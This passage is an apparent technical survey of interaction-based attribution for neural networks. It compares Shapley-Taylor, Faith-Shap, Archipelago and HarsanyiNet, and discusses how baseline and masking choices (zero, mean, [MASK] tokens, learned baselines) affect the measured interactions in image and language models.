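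where the B's are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, prove that without the limit on |T| this sum equals I(S). As k rises from 1 to the number of variables, the scores therefore change from Shapley values into Harsanyi dividends.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the adjusted single scores can have the wrong sign. Their example is x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c·x_1·x_2·x_3, where every variable is 1 if present and 0 if masked. They report adjusted single scores of 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6. The objection still holds, because for c greater than 6 each variable gets a negative score even though adding it to any context raises the output by at least 1.

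### Shapley-Taylor: dividing only what is left over

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues makes the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅) by construction. The user chooses a top order k. Sets smaller than k get their Harsanyi dividends, and sets of exactly k variables get

STI(S) = (k/n) · Σ over all T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|).

Here the context consists of the variables that come before every member of S in a random order. The dividend of a larger set T counts toward S only when the members of S are the last k members of T in that order. All C(|T|, k) k-member subsets of T are equally likely to come last, so the index divides I(T) equally among them. For the three-way AND with k = 2, the index is w/3 for each pair and 0 for each single variable, which adds up to w. With k = 3, it is w for the triple and 0 for everything else.

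The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and its values sum to the output, but it does not satisfy the recursive axiom. Several indices meet the first four requirements. Only Shapley-Taylor also satisfies the interaction distribution axiom, which requires that a pure AND contribute nothing to any smaller set below the top order.

Patel and colleagues criticize the Shapley-Taylor index because the pair score for the three-way AND is 0 at k = 3, however large w is. This seems a weak objection, since the triple then has a score of its own. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) raises a more serious one. Suppose eleven people work on a task. Each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, but anyone working alone produces 0. The full team produces 11 − 55 × 0.1 = 5.5. At k = 2, the index gives every individual 0, because individual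 scores depend only on what each person produces alone. The 5.5 is then divided among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1, even though friction within each pair reduces the team's output by 0.1.

### Faith-Shap: the best fit of limited order

Tsai and colleagues start instead from the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear fit to the 2^n masked outputs. Their index, Faith-Shap, extends the fit to interactions. It chooses scores E(T) for all sets of up to k variables so as to minimize

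Σ over all S ⊆ N of μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ over all T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ k of E(T) ]².

The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)] and infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit must be exact there. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index obtained from such a fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom and whose values sum to the output. It does not satisfy the recursive or interaction distribution axioms, which they regard as less natural.

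The three-way AND can be fit by hand with k = 2. By symmetry, each variable gets the same score a and each pair the same score b. The fit must be exact on the full input, so 3a + 3b = w, which gives b = w/3 − a. With one variable present, the fit predicts a. With two present, it predicts 2a + b = a + w/3. The true output is 0 in all six of these cases, and they have equal weight, so the fit minimizes a² + (a + w/3)². The solution is a = −w/6, which gives b = w/2.

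The single scores of −w/6 are coefficients that offset the pair scores. They don't mean that any variable lowers the output, since no masked input shows such an effect. Even with this offset, the fit is wrong by w/6 on each of those six inputs.

In terms of dividends, Faith-Shap is

E(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) · [|S| / (k + |S|)] · C(k, |S|) · Σ over all T ⊃ S with |T| > k of [C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|)] · I(T).

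For three variables and k = 2, Faith-Shap coincides with the n-Shapley values. They differ with four variables: for a four-way AND, each pair gets 3w/10 under Faith-Shap and w/3 under n-Shapley. If all masked inputs have equal weight and the fit need not be exact anywhere, the result is Faith-Banzhaf, whose values need not sum to the output. For the three-way AND, Faith-Banzhaf also gives each pair w/2, but its prediction for the full input is only 7w/8.

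In the team example, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description. Tsai and colleagues also applied Faith-Shap to a BERT language model that classifies film reviews. "Never" and "forgot" had negative scores on their own but an interaction of +0.818. In a negative review that mentioned "the only good element" of a film, "only" and "good" had an interaction of −0.375.

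### Why the pair scores differ

The table collects the results for ANDs of strength w. Except in the last column, the AND has three variables.

| Index | Each variable | Each pair | Total, singles and pairs | Each pair in a four-way AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 (the triple has w) | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | w/3 | w/2 | 2.5w | w/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | w/4 | w/2 | 2.25w | w/4 |
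| n-Shapley values, order 2 | −w/6 | w/2 | w | w/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | w/3 | w | w/6 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −w/6 | w/2 | w | 3w/10 |

A formula that Tsai and colleagues discuss explains the pair columns. Suppose each variable outside the pair is present with probability x, independently of the others. A dividend with r members outside the pair then has weight x^r. The Harsanyi dividend sets x to 0, and the Banzhaf index sets it to 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages uniformly over x from 0 to 1. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 averages with density 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to heavily masked contexts, and Faith-Shap at order 2 uses 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to contexts with about half the variables present. When r = 1, the average weight is the mean of x, which is 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 for Faith-Shap, so the columns show w/3 and w/2.

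The disagreement about pairs is therefore about how much of the input to hide while testing them. Axioms settle it only for someone who already accepts them, and there is little reason to accept the less familiar ones, such as interaction distribution, except that they produce a particular index.

### What averaging gains and loses

Averaging produces far fewer numbers. With ten variables, an index of order 2 has 10 scores for single variables and 45 for pairs, compared with 1,023 dividends.

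The scores are also less sensitive than the dividend to errors in individual outputs. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in a pair's dividend, which combines four outputs, has standard deviation 2σ. With ten variables, the Banzhaf score of a pair averages over 256 contexts, which reduces the standard deviation to σ/8. For the Shapley interaction index it is higher, about 0.34σ, because the empty context gets as much weight as all 70 contexts of size four together.

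Averaging also limits the influence of a few unusual masked inputs. In the team example, the only irregularity is that a person working alone produces nothing. This changes the output for only 11 of the 2,048 possible teams, but it gives every triple a dividend of −3, every set of four a dividend of +4, and the full team a dividend of −11. Inputs with only one visible variable are also among the least natural a network can receive, so it makes sense to limit their influence.

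The main drawback is that high-order effects also appear as pair effects. In "not only good", the pair "not" and "only" has a dividend of 0.7 but a Shapley interaction index of 0.7 + 3.6/2 = 2.5. Most of that score comes from the three-word effect, but you can't tell this from the score alone. The three-way AND has the same order-2 Faith-Shap scores as a function that has no three-way term and instead adds w/2 for each pair present and subtracts w/6 for each variable present. An order-2 index therefore can't show whether a network relies on high-order interactions.

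Opposite effects can also cancel. In a majority vote among three variables, the output is 1 if at least two are present. Any pair has a second difference of +1 with the third variable masked and −1 with it present, so the Shapley interaction index is 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the index for this, since the function depends on combinations of votes, and their own index gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap at order 2 also gives each pair 0, and it gives each variable 1/3, which makes a majority vote look like a simple sum.

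### Cheaper variants

Archipelago, a method from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, replaces the average over all contexts with an average over two. Its detector scores a pair by

½ · { [Δ_ij v(∅)]² + [Δ_ij v(N∖{i, j})]² },

which uses one context with every other variable masked and one with every other variable present. For ten variables, scoring all 45 pairs takes 112 masked inputs instead of 1,024. The squares prevent cancellation, so each pair in the majority vote scores 1. They also remove the sign and change the units, and a pair in the three-way AND scores w²/2.

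The detector misses interactions that appear only when some of the other variables are present and the rest are masked. Tsang and colleagues assume that such interactions are unlikely among more than three variables, because a meaningless placeholder should not combine with real words. They tested the detector on four synthetic functions of 40 variables. It ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four, while the Shapley interaction index did so on one and was near chance on the other three. However, they built the functions around interactions that appear in the detector's two contexts, which weakens this evidence.

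Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into disjoint groups and gives each group I the score v(I) − v(∅). Janizek and colleagues point out that this is the group's total contribution, not an interaction. In Tsang and colleagues' example, "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the second difference for "bad" and "awful" is positive because the words are partly redundant, while their joint contribution is negative. Archipelago reports the joint contribution, which is easier to understand but does not measure how the words interact.

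*Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) instead summarizes all the interactions within a chosen set A in one signed number. This number is the Shapley value of A, treated as a single player, minus the sum of the Shapley values that its members would each have if the rest of A were absent. For a pair it equals the Shapley interaction index, so a pair in the three-way AND again gets w/2. In dividend terms, it is the sum of I(T)/(|T∖A| + 1) over all sets T that contain at least two members of A.

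Positive and negative interactions within A can cancel in this sum. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divide A into groups, treat each group as a single player, and add up the groups' Shapley values, each computed with the rest of A absent. Their second measure is the largest total that any grouping gives minus the smallest. To reduce computation in text, they estimate these extremes by sampling and allow only groups of consecutive words, which excludes a group such as "not" and "good" in "not only good".

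All of these methods still depend on the baseline value, because they use the same masked outputs. In the earlier example of x_1 · x_2 · x_3, the Shapley interaction index of each pair is 4 with a baseline of 0 but 1.5 with a baseline of 1. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) accordingly treats the baseline and the masking scheme as modeling decisions that define the game before any index is computed.

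## Fixed stand-ins: zero, the mean, a [MASK] token and zeroed ReLU feature maps

Many experimenters pick a simple stand-in, state it in the paper and use it for every network they compare. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, for example, uses zeroed features for images, a [MASK] token for text, and the center of each cluster for three-dimensional point clouds. A fixed stand-in needs no training, unlike a learned baseline. It also takes only one run of the network per masked input, while averaging over replacement values takes many.

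### Images: black, average color and blur

Zero is the simplest stand-in for an image patch. In raw pixel values, zero means black. But image software commonly subtracts the training images' average color before a picture enters the network, and a zero inserted after that step means the average color. "Zero baseline" is therefore ambiguous for pixels unless the paper states whether the zero is inserted before or after the subtraction.

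The mean can be a single color, averaged over all pixels in all training images, or a separate average for each pixel position. It is appealing because it lies in the middle of the data rather than at an extreme. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, which keeps the masked image closer to a natural one. Blur applies the same rule to every image, but the values it inserts depend on the image.

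Qin and colleagues summarize the usual objections. Zero and the mean can add black or gray spots that act as artificial information, while blur removes fine detail but leaves broad patterns of color and brightness. A blurred patch of clear sky still looks like sky, so the network's output may hardly change even if it relies on that patch. For point clouds, moving all of a cluster's points to their average position has a similar weakness, because it destroys the cluster's shape but preserves its location.

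Another problem with fixed values is that masking a variable that already equals its baseline value changes nothing, so every dividend that includes it is exactly zero. In MNIST, for example, handwritten digits are white on black. The gaps on the left side of a 3 help to distinguish it from an 8, but with a black baseline, a patch that lies entirely in a gap has no measured interactions.

### Zeroed feature maps

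In the image experiments in their appendix, Cheng and colleagues mask an intermediate layer instead of pixels. They use VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet, three convolutional networks for image classification. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces one number per position. After a ReLU, the result is a feature map, a grid of positions with one channel for each filter.

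Let f be the part of the network up to the chosen ReLU, and let g be the rest, including the conversion to log-odds. Pixel masking computes g(f(x_S)). Feature-map masking computes

v(S) = g(M_S f(x)),

where M_S sets the selected patches outside S to zero and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the complete image through the network up to the second ReLU in VGG-11 or VGG-16, or the first in AlexNet.
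2. Divide the feature map into an 8 by 8 grid of patches.
3. Choose ten patches at random from the central 6 by 6, which excludes the 28 patches along the edge.
4. For each of the 1,024 combinations, set the masked patches to zero and run the remaining layers.
5. Compute the AND and OR interactions, and average their strength at each order over 50 test images.

The other 54 patches stay visible throughout. Even with all ten variables masked, the map is 84% intact.

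The argument for using zero after a ReLU is that it already means the unit did not fire, since a ReLU outputs zero when its filter's response is zero or negative. Later layers receive such zeros with practically every image. A black pixel in the input, by contrast, can be the real color of a tire, a shadow or a cat.

Blacking out pixels can also create features. Consider a row of four pixels with brightness 0.6, and a filter that subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbor. The filter outputs 0, 0, 0. Blacking out the two left pixels changes the row to 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and the output to 0, 0.6, 0, which indicates an edge that was not in the original image. Feature-map masking avoids this artifact because the early filters process the complete image.

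Zeroed features can still be unusual inputs to the later layers. One inactive unit is ordinary, but masking a patch zeroes all its channels at once. If some filters respond to light-to-dark edges, some to dark-to-light edges and others to plain colors, real images may rarely leave them all inactive in the same patch. The next convolution also adds a constant bias to each filter's response, so in the middle of a zeroed patch, a filter with a bias of 0.3 still outputs 0.3 after its ReLU. Where a zeroed patch meets an intact one, later filters can respond to the boundary much as the edge filter did.

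Another limit is that a feature depends on more than the pixel directly beneath it. In the standard VGG-16 design, each position after the second ReLU depends on a 5 by 5 block of pixels. On 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images, one patch covers 4 by 4 positions, which together depend on an 8 by 8 block, or 64 pixels instead of 16. Every pixel beneath a masked patch also affects at least one feature in a neighboring patch, so masking one patch never completely hides any of its pixels. The overlap matters less for 224 by 224 images, where a patch covers 28 by 28 positions and depends on a 32 by 32 block.

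The method therefore measures interactions between features in the later layers. Early layers combine neighboring pixels into edges before any masking takes place, so these combinations don't count toward the order. A "second-order" interaction between two patches of a CIFAR-10 image can involve more than a hundred pixels.

Cheng and colleagues describe their baseline inconsistently. A footnote in the main text gives the average color across all pixels in all images, but the appendix gives zeroed features. The appendix is probably the better guide to the experiments, since it specifies the layers and the grid, and *Towards the Dynamics* reports the same settings. Anyone who rebuilt the experiments from the main text alone would use a different baseline and therefore measure interactions in a different game.

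### HarsanyiNet: a network built around zero

An ordinary network has no rule that a zero must mean absence. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, designed a network that does. Each of its internal units has a receptive field R, the set of input variables that can affect it. If z(x) is the unit's output on the original input, its output on a masked input must be

z(x_S) = z(x) if S contains all of R, and 0 otherwise.

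Masking any member of R thus forces the unit to zero, while masking anything outside R leaves it unchanged. The design enforces this rule layer by layer. Each unit has some units in earlier layers as its children and computes a weighted sum of their outputs. It then multiplies the sum by 1 if all the children are nonzero and by 0 otherwise, and applies a ReLU. Its receptive field is the union of its children's receptive fields. Training determines both the weights and the choice of children, using a smooth approximation of the all-or-nothing multiplication.

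The network's output is a weighted sum of all its units, so its dividends can be read off directly. Suppose unit A depends on variables 1 and 2, unit B depends on variables 2 and 3, and unit C has A and B as its children.

| Unit | Receptive field | Output | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {1, 2} | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | {2, 3} | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The contributions are the Harsanyi dividends, and they sum to 2.5. Masking variable 3 switches off B and C, leaving a sum of 2. Dividing each contribution equally among the variables in its receptive field gives Shapley values of 1.5, 1.0 and 0, which also sum to 2.5. Computing these values takes one run of the network, whereas sampling methods typically needed thousands for reasonably accurate estimates. In tests with up to 12 variables, they matched exact Shapley values to within about one part in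 a million.

For images, Chen and colleagues first apply a convolution, max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small region) and a ReLU. They then treat the features at each location as one variable, which they mask by setting those features to zero. They say they chose zero because the ReLU makes it a simple baseline. The network classified 99.16% of MNIST digits and 89.34% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the design can handle real tasks.

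In HarsanyiNet, a dividend corresponds to actual units that switch off when a member of the set is missing. This makes it the clearest case for a zero baseline, but the correspondence comes from the architecture, so it isn't evidence that zero works the same way in VGG-16 or a language model. The image version also has the overlap problem, because its variables are features rather than separate blocks of pixels.

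### Text: BERT's mask token and its substitutes

BERT has a stand-in from its own training, the [MASK] token. Its developers hid some of the words in each training passage, mostly behind this token, and trained the model to recover them. Cheng and colleagues insert the token, number 103 in BERT's vocabulary, when they study a BERT-Medium model that classifies film reviews.

The token therefore has a learned meaning, "some word belongs here", which is a good reason to use it. That isn't quite the same as "no word", and BERT can often infer a predictable word from its context, so masking may not remove all of that word's effect. The amount of masking also differs from training, where [MASK] replaced about 12% of tokens. If ten words of a twenty-word review are variables, the masked versions hide 25% of the words on average and up to 50%.

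Decoder-only models such as Llama and Qwen learn to predict the next token and normally have no mask token. Qin and colleagues describe replacing words with a "dedicated [MASK] token", but their appendix shows that they use tokens meant for other purposes. They prefer the token for unknown words and otherwise use the padding token, which normally fills out short sequences. In many models, another special token serves as padding. The table lists the tokens they insert and the usual role of each.

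| Model | Inserted token and ID | Usual role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, InternLM2-7B | unknown word (0) | rare or absent; Llama 2 and Mistral split unfamiliar characters into bytes |
| Llama-3-8B | reserved token (128255) | a spare slot with no assigned use |
| Llama-MoE-v2 | end of turn (128009) | ends a message in a chat |
| Qwen2-7B base | added padding token (151646) | probably none |
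| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | image padding (151654) | probably none in a text-only model |
| most other Qwen models | end of text (151643) | separates documents |
| OLMo and OLMoE | padding (1) | filler that attention normally ignores |
| OLMo 2 | end of text (100257) | separates documents |

None of these models learned to treat its inserted token as a sign for a hidden word. Some of the tokens probably never appeared in training, so use in context did little or nothing to shape their embeddings. Others did appear, but with a different meaning. An end-of-text token in the middle of a question, for instance, suggests that the words before it belong to an unrelated document. Qin and colleagues argue that token replacement removes a word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artifacts. This is plausible for BERT but hard to accept for most of the models in the table.

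Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the same justification for masking words in GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models. The only special token in GPT-2's original vocabulary is an end-of-text marker, so researchers have to borrow or add a mask token. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, describe their stand-in as a baseline vector for a "no-information state". They replace the embeddings of all the tokens in a word together, so that no part of the word stays visible. Whether the vector really carries no information depends on how each model's layers respond to it.

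An all-zero embedding avoids borrowing a token, but the masked position can still affect the other words. In transformers, attention scores determine how much each position draws on the others. Llama's attention layers have no bias terms, so a zero embedding gets a score of 0 in the first layer. The softmax then exponentiates the scores, and e^0 = 1. If two other words have scores of 2 and 1, they receive

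(7.39 + 2.72) / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 91%

of the attention between them. The remaining 9% goes to a position that contributes nothing, which weakens the signal from the visible words.

Deletion removes the word altogether. It needs no special token and often leaves readable text, so it suits methods such as ContextCite that remove whole sentences. Deleting a single word moves every later word to a new position, so the remaining text is not held strictly constant. It can also change the sentence's meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "The film was not good".

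Attention masking leaves the word in place but stops other positions from attending to it. The experimenter sets the attention scores for that word to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The mask has to apply in every layer, or the word's information could reach other positions through an unmasked layer. This removes the word's content without inserting a substitute, and the remaining words keep their positions. However, masked positions in training are usually padding at the beginning or end of a sequence, so a gap in the middle of a sentence may still differ from what the model was trained on.

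### What a shared convention allows

Fixed stand-ins can be criticized as arbitrary, since no theorem favors black over gray or an unknown-word token over a padding token. But a common rule still permits comparisons. *Towards the Dynamics* and Cheng and colleagues both apply their settings uniformly to all their networks and use them to follow interactions during training. If the stand-in stays the same between training stages, a change in the interactions must come from the network. That change could, however, be in how the network responds to the stand-in rather than in how it combines the original inputs.

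Comparisons between models are harder to interpret, because the same masking rule can affect each model differently. Lou and colleagues count an interaction as shared if it has the same sign in two language models. By their measure, shared interactions accounted for about 61% to 77% of the prediction score among the more advanced models. The figures were lower for BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and Falcon-7B, and they attribute this to a greater reliance on patterns specific to one model. The masking rule may also contribute, because BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words and the decoder-only models did not, so a "no-information" vector may not be equally uninformative in all of them. This difference can't fully explain the lower figures, since Falcon-7B is also decoder-only.

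The stand-in sometimes changes within a comparison. Qin and colleagues measure how much a model's interactions change when only the formatting of the prompt changes, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and find that larger models are more stable. Each score uses the same stand-in for both prompts, so it is a fair test of one model. Across the Qwen3 series, however, the inserted token is image padding for the 8B and 14B models and end-of-text for the three smallest models and the 32B model. Part of the difference between sizes could therefore come from the token. The change of token is unlikely to explain the overall trend, because the Qwen2.5 models all use the end-of-text token and also become more stable with size.

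## The case for a correct baseline learned from the network

A fixed stand-in is a convention that the experimenter settles before looking at the network. Ren and colleagues argue that the choice has a correct answer, which differs between networks and which training can find. They judge a baseline value by what masking does to the interactions. Replacing a variable with its correct baseline value should remove every interaction that contains the variable and create no new ones. An incorrect value leaves part of the variable's effect in place, and the remainder shows up as extra interactions. They therefore define the optimal baseline b* as the one that produces the fewest salient interactions:

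b* = the b that minimizes Σ over inputs x of |Ω(x)|, where Ω(x) = {S : |I(S)| > τ}.

Here |Ω(x)| is the number of interactions on input x whose strength exceeds a threshold τ. Each variable has one baseline value, shared by all inputs in the dataset.

### One product, two baselines

The example function is w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), which outputs w at the input (3, 4). The product is zero whenever x_p = 2 or x_q = 3. The table compares these baseline values with a baseline of 1 for both variables.

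| | Baseline (2, 3) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 2w |
| I(p) | 0 | −4w |
| I(q) | 0 | −3w |
| I(pq) | w | 6w |
| Shapley value of p | w/2 | −w |
| Shapley value of q | w/2 | 0 |

The baseline (2, 3) gives a single interaction, split equally between the two variables. With the baseline (1, 1), masking p changes the first factor from 1 to −1 instead of 0, so the second factor still affects the output. Describing the same product now takes four dividends, and q appears to contribute nothing.

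### How wrong baselines multiply interactions

The same thing happens in longer products. Suppose the function is w times the product of (x_j − δ_j) over all j in a set S, so that δ_j is the value that switches factor j off. Masking variable j changes its factor from x_j − δ_j to b_j − δ_j, a difference of x_j − b_j. The dividend of a subset T takes this difference for each member of T and leaves the other variables masked:

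I(T) = w · [the product of (x_j − b_j) over j in T] · [the product of (b_j − δ_j) over j in S but not in T].

If a variable outside T has the correct baseline, b_j − δ_j is zero and so is the whole dividend. The dividend can therefore be nonzero only if T includes every variable with a correct baseline. Each of the m′ variables with wrong baselines can be in T or not, so there are up to 2^m′ interactions. Ren and colleagues prove this theorem and also show that at most C(m′, k − |S| + m′) of these interactions have order k. A product of five variables with three wrong baselines has one interaction of order 2, three of order 3, three of order 4 and one of order 5. When all the baselines are wrong, the total of 2^m′ includes the constant v(∅), as in the second column of the table.

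The baseline can greatly change the apparent order of interactions. Suppose the function is x_1·x_2·x_3·x_4·x_5 and every input equals 1. A baseline of 0 gives one fifth-order interaction of strength 1. A baseline of 0.5 gives 31 interactions, each of strength 1/32, plus a constant of 1/32. Twenty of the 31 are pairs or triples, so anyone using the second baseline would conclude that the function relies mainly on them.

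### Learning the baseline values

Counting interactions directly is impractical, because n input variables have 2^n subsets and a count has no useful gradient for gradient descent to use. The theorem suggests reducing low-order effects instead, which takes less computation. If wrong baselines break high-order interactions into low-order ones, doing this should move the baseline values toward the correct ones.

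Ren and colleagues measure these effects by restoring one variable i to a context S of m others. The change in output, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is the sum of the dividends I(L ∪ {i}) over all L ⊆ S. It therefore contains no interaction of more than m + 1 variables. They propose two losses, both summed over inputs x, variables i and context sizes m up to a limit λ:

L_marginal = Σ of the average of |v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)| over contexts S of size m,

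L_Shapley = Σ of the absolute value of the average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over contexts S of size m.

Positive and negative effects in different contexts can cancel in L_Shapley before the absolute value is taken, but not in L_marginal. The limit λ is half the number of variables for tables and a fifth for images. Sampling 100 contexts of each size keeps the computation manageable. On one graphics card, learning the baseline took about an hour for a 12-column table of census data and three hours and 44 minutes for a ResNet-20 image classifier.

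For the product at (3, 4), the part of the loss with m = 0 is

|w| · ( |3 − b_p| · |b_q − 3| + |4 − b_q| · |b_p − 2| ).

It equals 7|w| at the baseline (1, 1) and 0 at (2, 3). But it is also 0 at (3, 4), where the baseline equals the input and masking changes nothing. The method avoids this trivial solution by using many inputs, since one baseline can't equal all of them.

A milder form of the problem remains. If the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, restoring variable i from its baseline b_i to its actual value x_i changes the output by w_i(x_i − b_i) in every context. The sum of the absolute values of these changes over the dataset is smallest when b_i is the median of x_i. For an additive model, minimizing the losses therefore gives a "correct" baseline that is a typical value in the data, whether or not that value represents the absence of a signal.

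The losses used to learn the baseline values directly penalize low-order effects, so finding mostly high-order interactions afterward is weak evidence that the network relies on them.

### Tests on images

To compare baselines, Ren and colleagues took 20 MNIST images and 20 CIFAR-10 images, divided each into an 8 by 8 grid and masked random cells. They then calculated

R = the average over images of [ Σ|I′(S)| − Σ|I_noise(S)| ] / Σ|I(S)|.

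I(S) is computed from the original image, I′(S) from the partly masked image, and I_noise(S) from white noise as a floor. Both interactions that survive masking and interactions that masking creates raise R, so a lower value is better.

| Baseline | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Conditional (replacements that fit the visible cells) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
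| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline has the lowest R on both datasets. Among the fixed baselines, the mean does much better than zero on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. However, R measures total interaction strength, which is close to what the losses reduce, so this test is not very independent.

The value of 1.17 is also odd, because R could not exceed 1 if the same baseline were used both to mask the cells and to compute the interactions. Every interaction involving a masked cell would vanish, and the others would stay the same. Either the calculation of I′ uses a second baseline, which also has to be chosen, or the sums contain considerable sampling error, because there are too many sets of cells (2^64) to enumerate.

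Another experiment started the baseline values at an adversarial image, one altered slightly to mislead the network. Learning reduced their distance to the unaltered image from 2.33 to 0.43 for LeNet on MNIST, but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the removal of high-order interactions that the attack had introduced. However, the learned baseline on MNIST is nearly a complete digit, and it is hard to see how that represents the absence of every input.

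### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true baseline of an MNIST pixel, so Ren and colleagues also generated 100 functions with known baselines, using sums, differences, products, powers and sigmoids (S-shaped functions with outputs between 0 and 1). All variables and true baselines were either 0 or 1. A learned baseline counted as correct if it was less than 0.5 away from the true baseline.

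Between 98.1% and 98.7% of the learned values were correct, depending on the loss and the starting values. This is less impressive because most of the true values are 0. Always answering 0 would be right for 187 of the 217 variables (86%) in the 20 functions listed in the paper's appendix. But the method reached about 98% even when every value started at 1, so the optimization works on functions of this kind. On a set of functions that other researchers designed to test interaction detectors, the method got 87% to 92% right.

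They also checked whether better baselines produce better Shapley values, using functions built from addition, subtraction and multiplication. They counted a value as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true one. Accuracy was 100% with the optimal baseline, 82.9% with a zero baseline, 81.3% with the baseline values in SHAP, 72.6% with the mean and 66.0% with conditional replacement. The appendix suggests that the optimal values here came from the definition rather than from training, in which case the 100% follows from algebra.

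A test on MNIST digits used a hand-built classifier that adds up the brightness of selected pixels. With the learned baseline, 96.8% of the Shapley values were correct, compared with about 93% for the alternatives. In a variant that counts a pixel only if it is also bright in the image, 90.87% were correct with the learned baseline and 90.86% with a zero baseline, so the advantage depends heavily on the details of the classifier.

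### Where the true answers come from

A bigger problem is that the "true" baselines come from the same preference for simplicity that the method optimizes. One of the test functions that Ren and colleagues use is 3.2·x_1·x_2 + 1.5·x_3·(x_4 − 1), with the input (1, 1, 1, 0). This form has two interactions, and the true Shapley values of x_3 and x_4 are −0.75 each. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the function also equals 3.2·x_1·x_2 + 1.5·x_3·x_4 − 1.5·x_3, which has three interactions, but they choose the shorter form by Occam's razor. With a baseline of 0, x_4 already has its baseline value, so it scores 0 and x_3 scores the full −1.5. The test marks these scores as wrong, even though they accurately describe what happens when the inputs change from all zeros to their actual values.

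Another test function includes the terms −5x_3 and 1.15(x_5 − 0.91), with both variables equal to 1. The expected scores are −5 and 0.10, which assume baselines of 0 and 0.91. But 1.15(x_5 − 0.91) is the same as 1.15x_5 − 1.05, and with a baseline of 0 for x_5 the score would be 1.15. With either baseline, the term is one first-order interaction. Counting the constant v(∅) as an interaction would favor 0.91, but other combinations of baselines also make the constant zero. The expected score of 0.10 therefore depends on how the formula is written.

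The labels are stranger for OR relationships, because Ren and colleagues treat the rarest state of an expression as its active state and choose baselines that avoid it. One function contains −sigmoid(3x_6 + 3x_7 + 3x_8 − 1.5). The sigmoid is 0.18 when all three variables are 0 and at least 0.82 when any of them is 1, so it is a soft OR. Its rarest state is all zeros, which makes the true baseline of each variable 1.

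In the film review that calls a movie "boring and disappointing", this rule would treat each adjective as being in its baseline state when it is present. Masking the adjectives would then change nothing, so neither would get a share of the negative score. The list of interactions would be as short as possible, but few people would say the words had been hidden.

### Is the simplest description the right one?

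Ren and colleagues defend their criterion with Occam's razor, arguing that the description with the fewest interactions may be closest to the network's actual logic. The argument has some merit, because choosing a baseline resembles choosing an origin for a polynomial, and writing x² − 4x + 4 as (x − 2)² makes its structure easier to see. Similarly, if a network computes a product such as (x − 2)(y − 3), a baseline of (1, 1) obscures it.

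But Occam's razor is normally used to choose between explanations of the same data, and changing the baseline changes the data. Only the output on the complete input is sure to stay the same. In the product example, the other three outputs are all 0 with the baseline (2, 3) and are 2w, −2w and −w with the baseline (1, 1). Each set of dividends exactly accounts for the four outputs obtained with its own baseline.

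The two baselines are better seen as answering different questions. With (2, 3), the Shapley values explain why the output is w rather than 0. With (1, 1), they explain why it is w rather than 2w, and a score of −w for p is a sensible part of that explanation. Some methods choose the baseline to make this kind of comparison. *GANMEX*, for example, is designed for one-versus-one attributions, which explain why an image classifier chose one class rather than another specific class. A baseline from the other class is right for that purpose, however many interactions it produces.

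Some functions also have no single switch-off point. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a variable a appears in two products. The first multiplies a − 0.5 by one factor that depends on b and another that depends on c. The second multiplies a + 0.5 by similar factors for d and e. Setting a to 0.5 switches off the first product but leaves the effect of d and e in the second, and setting it to −0.5 does the reverse, so neither value removes all of a's influence. With the other variables at their switch-off values, the two products give three interactions under either choice, and four if a is set to 0. The criterion therefore rules out 0 but doesn't favor 0.5 or −0.5. Ren and colleagues regard the two as equivalent baselines and say such cases are rare in their experiments. In the functions from other researchers, however, they could assign a true baseline to only 61 of 92 variables. The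 rest either had no interactions or took part in several that needed different values.

### A baseline at the decision threshold

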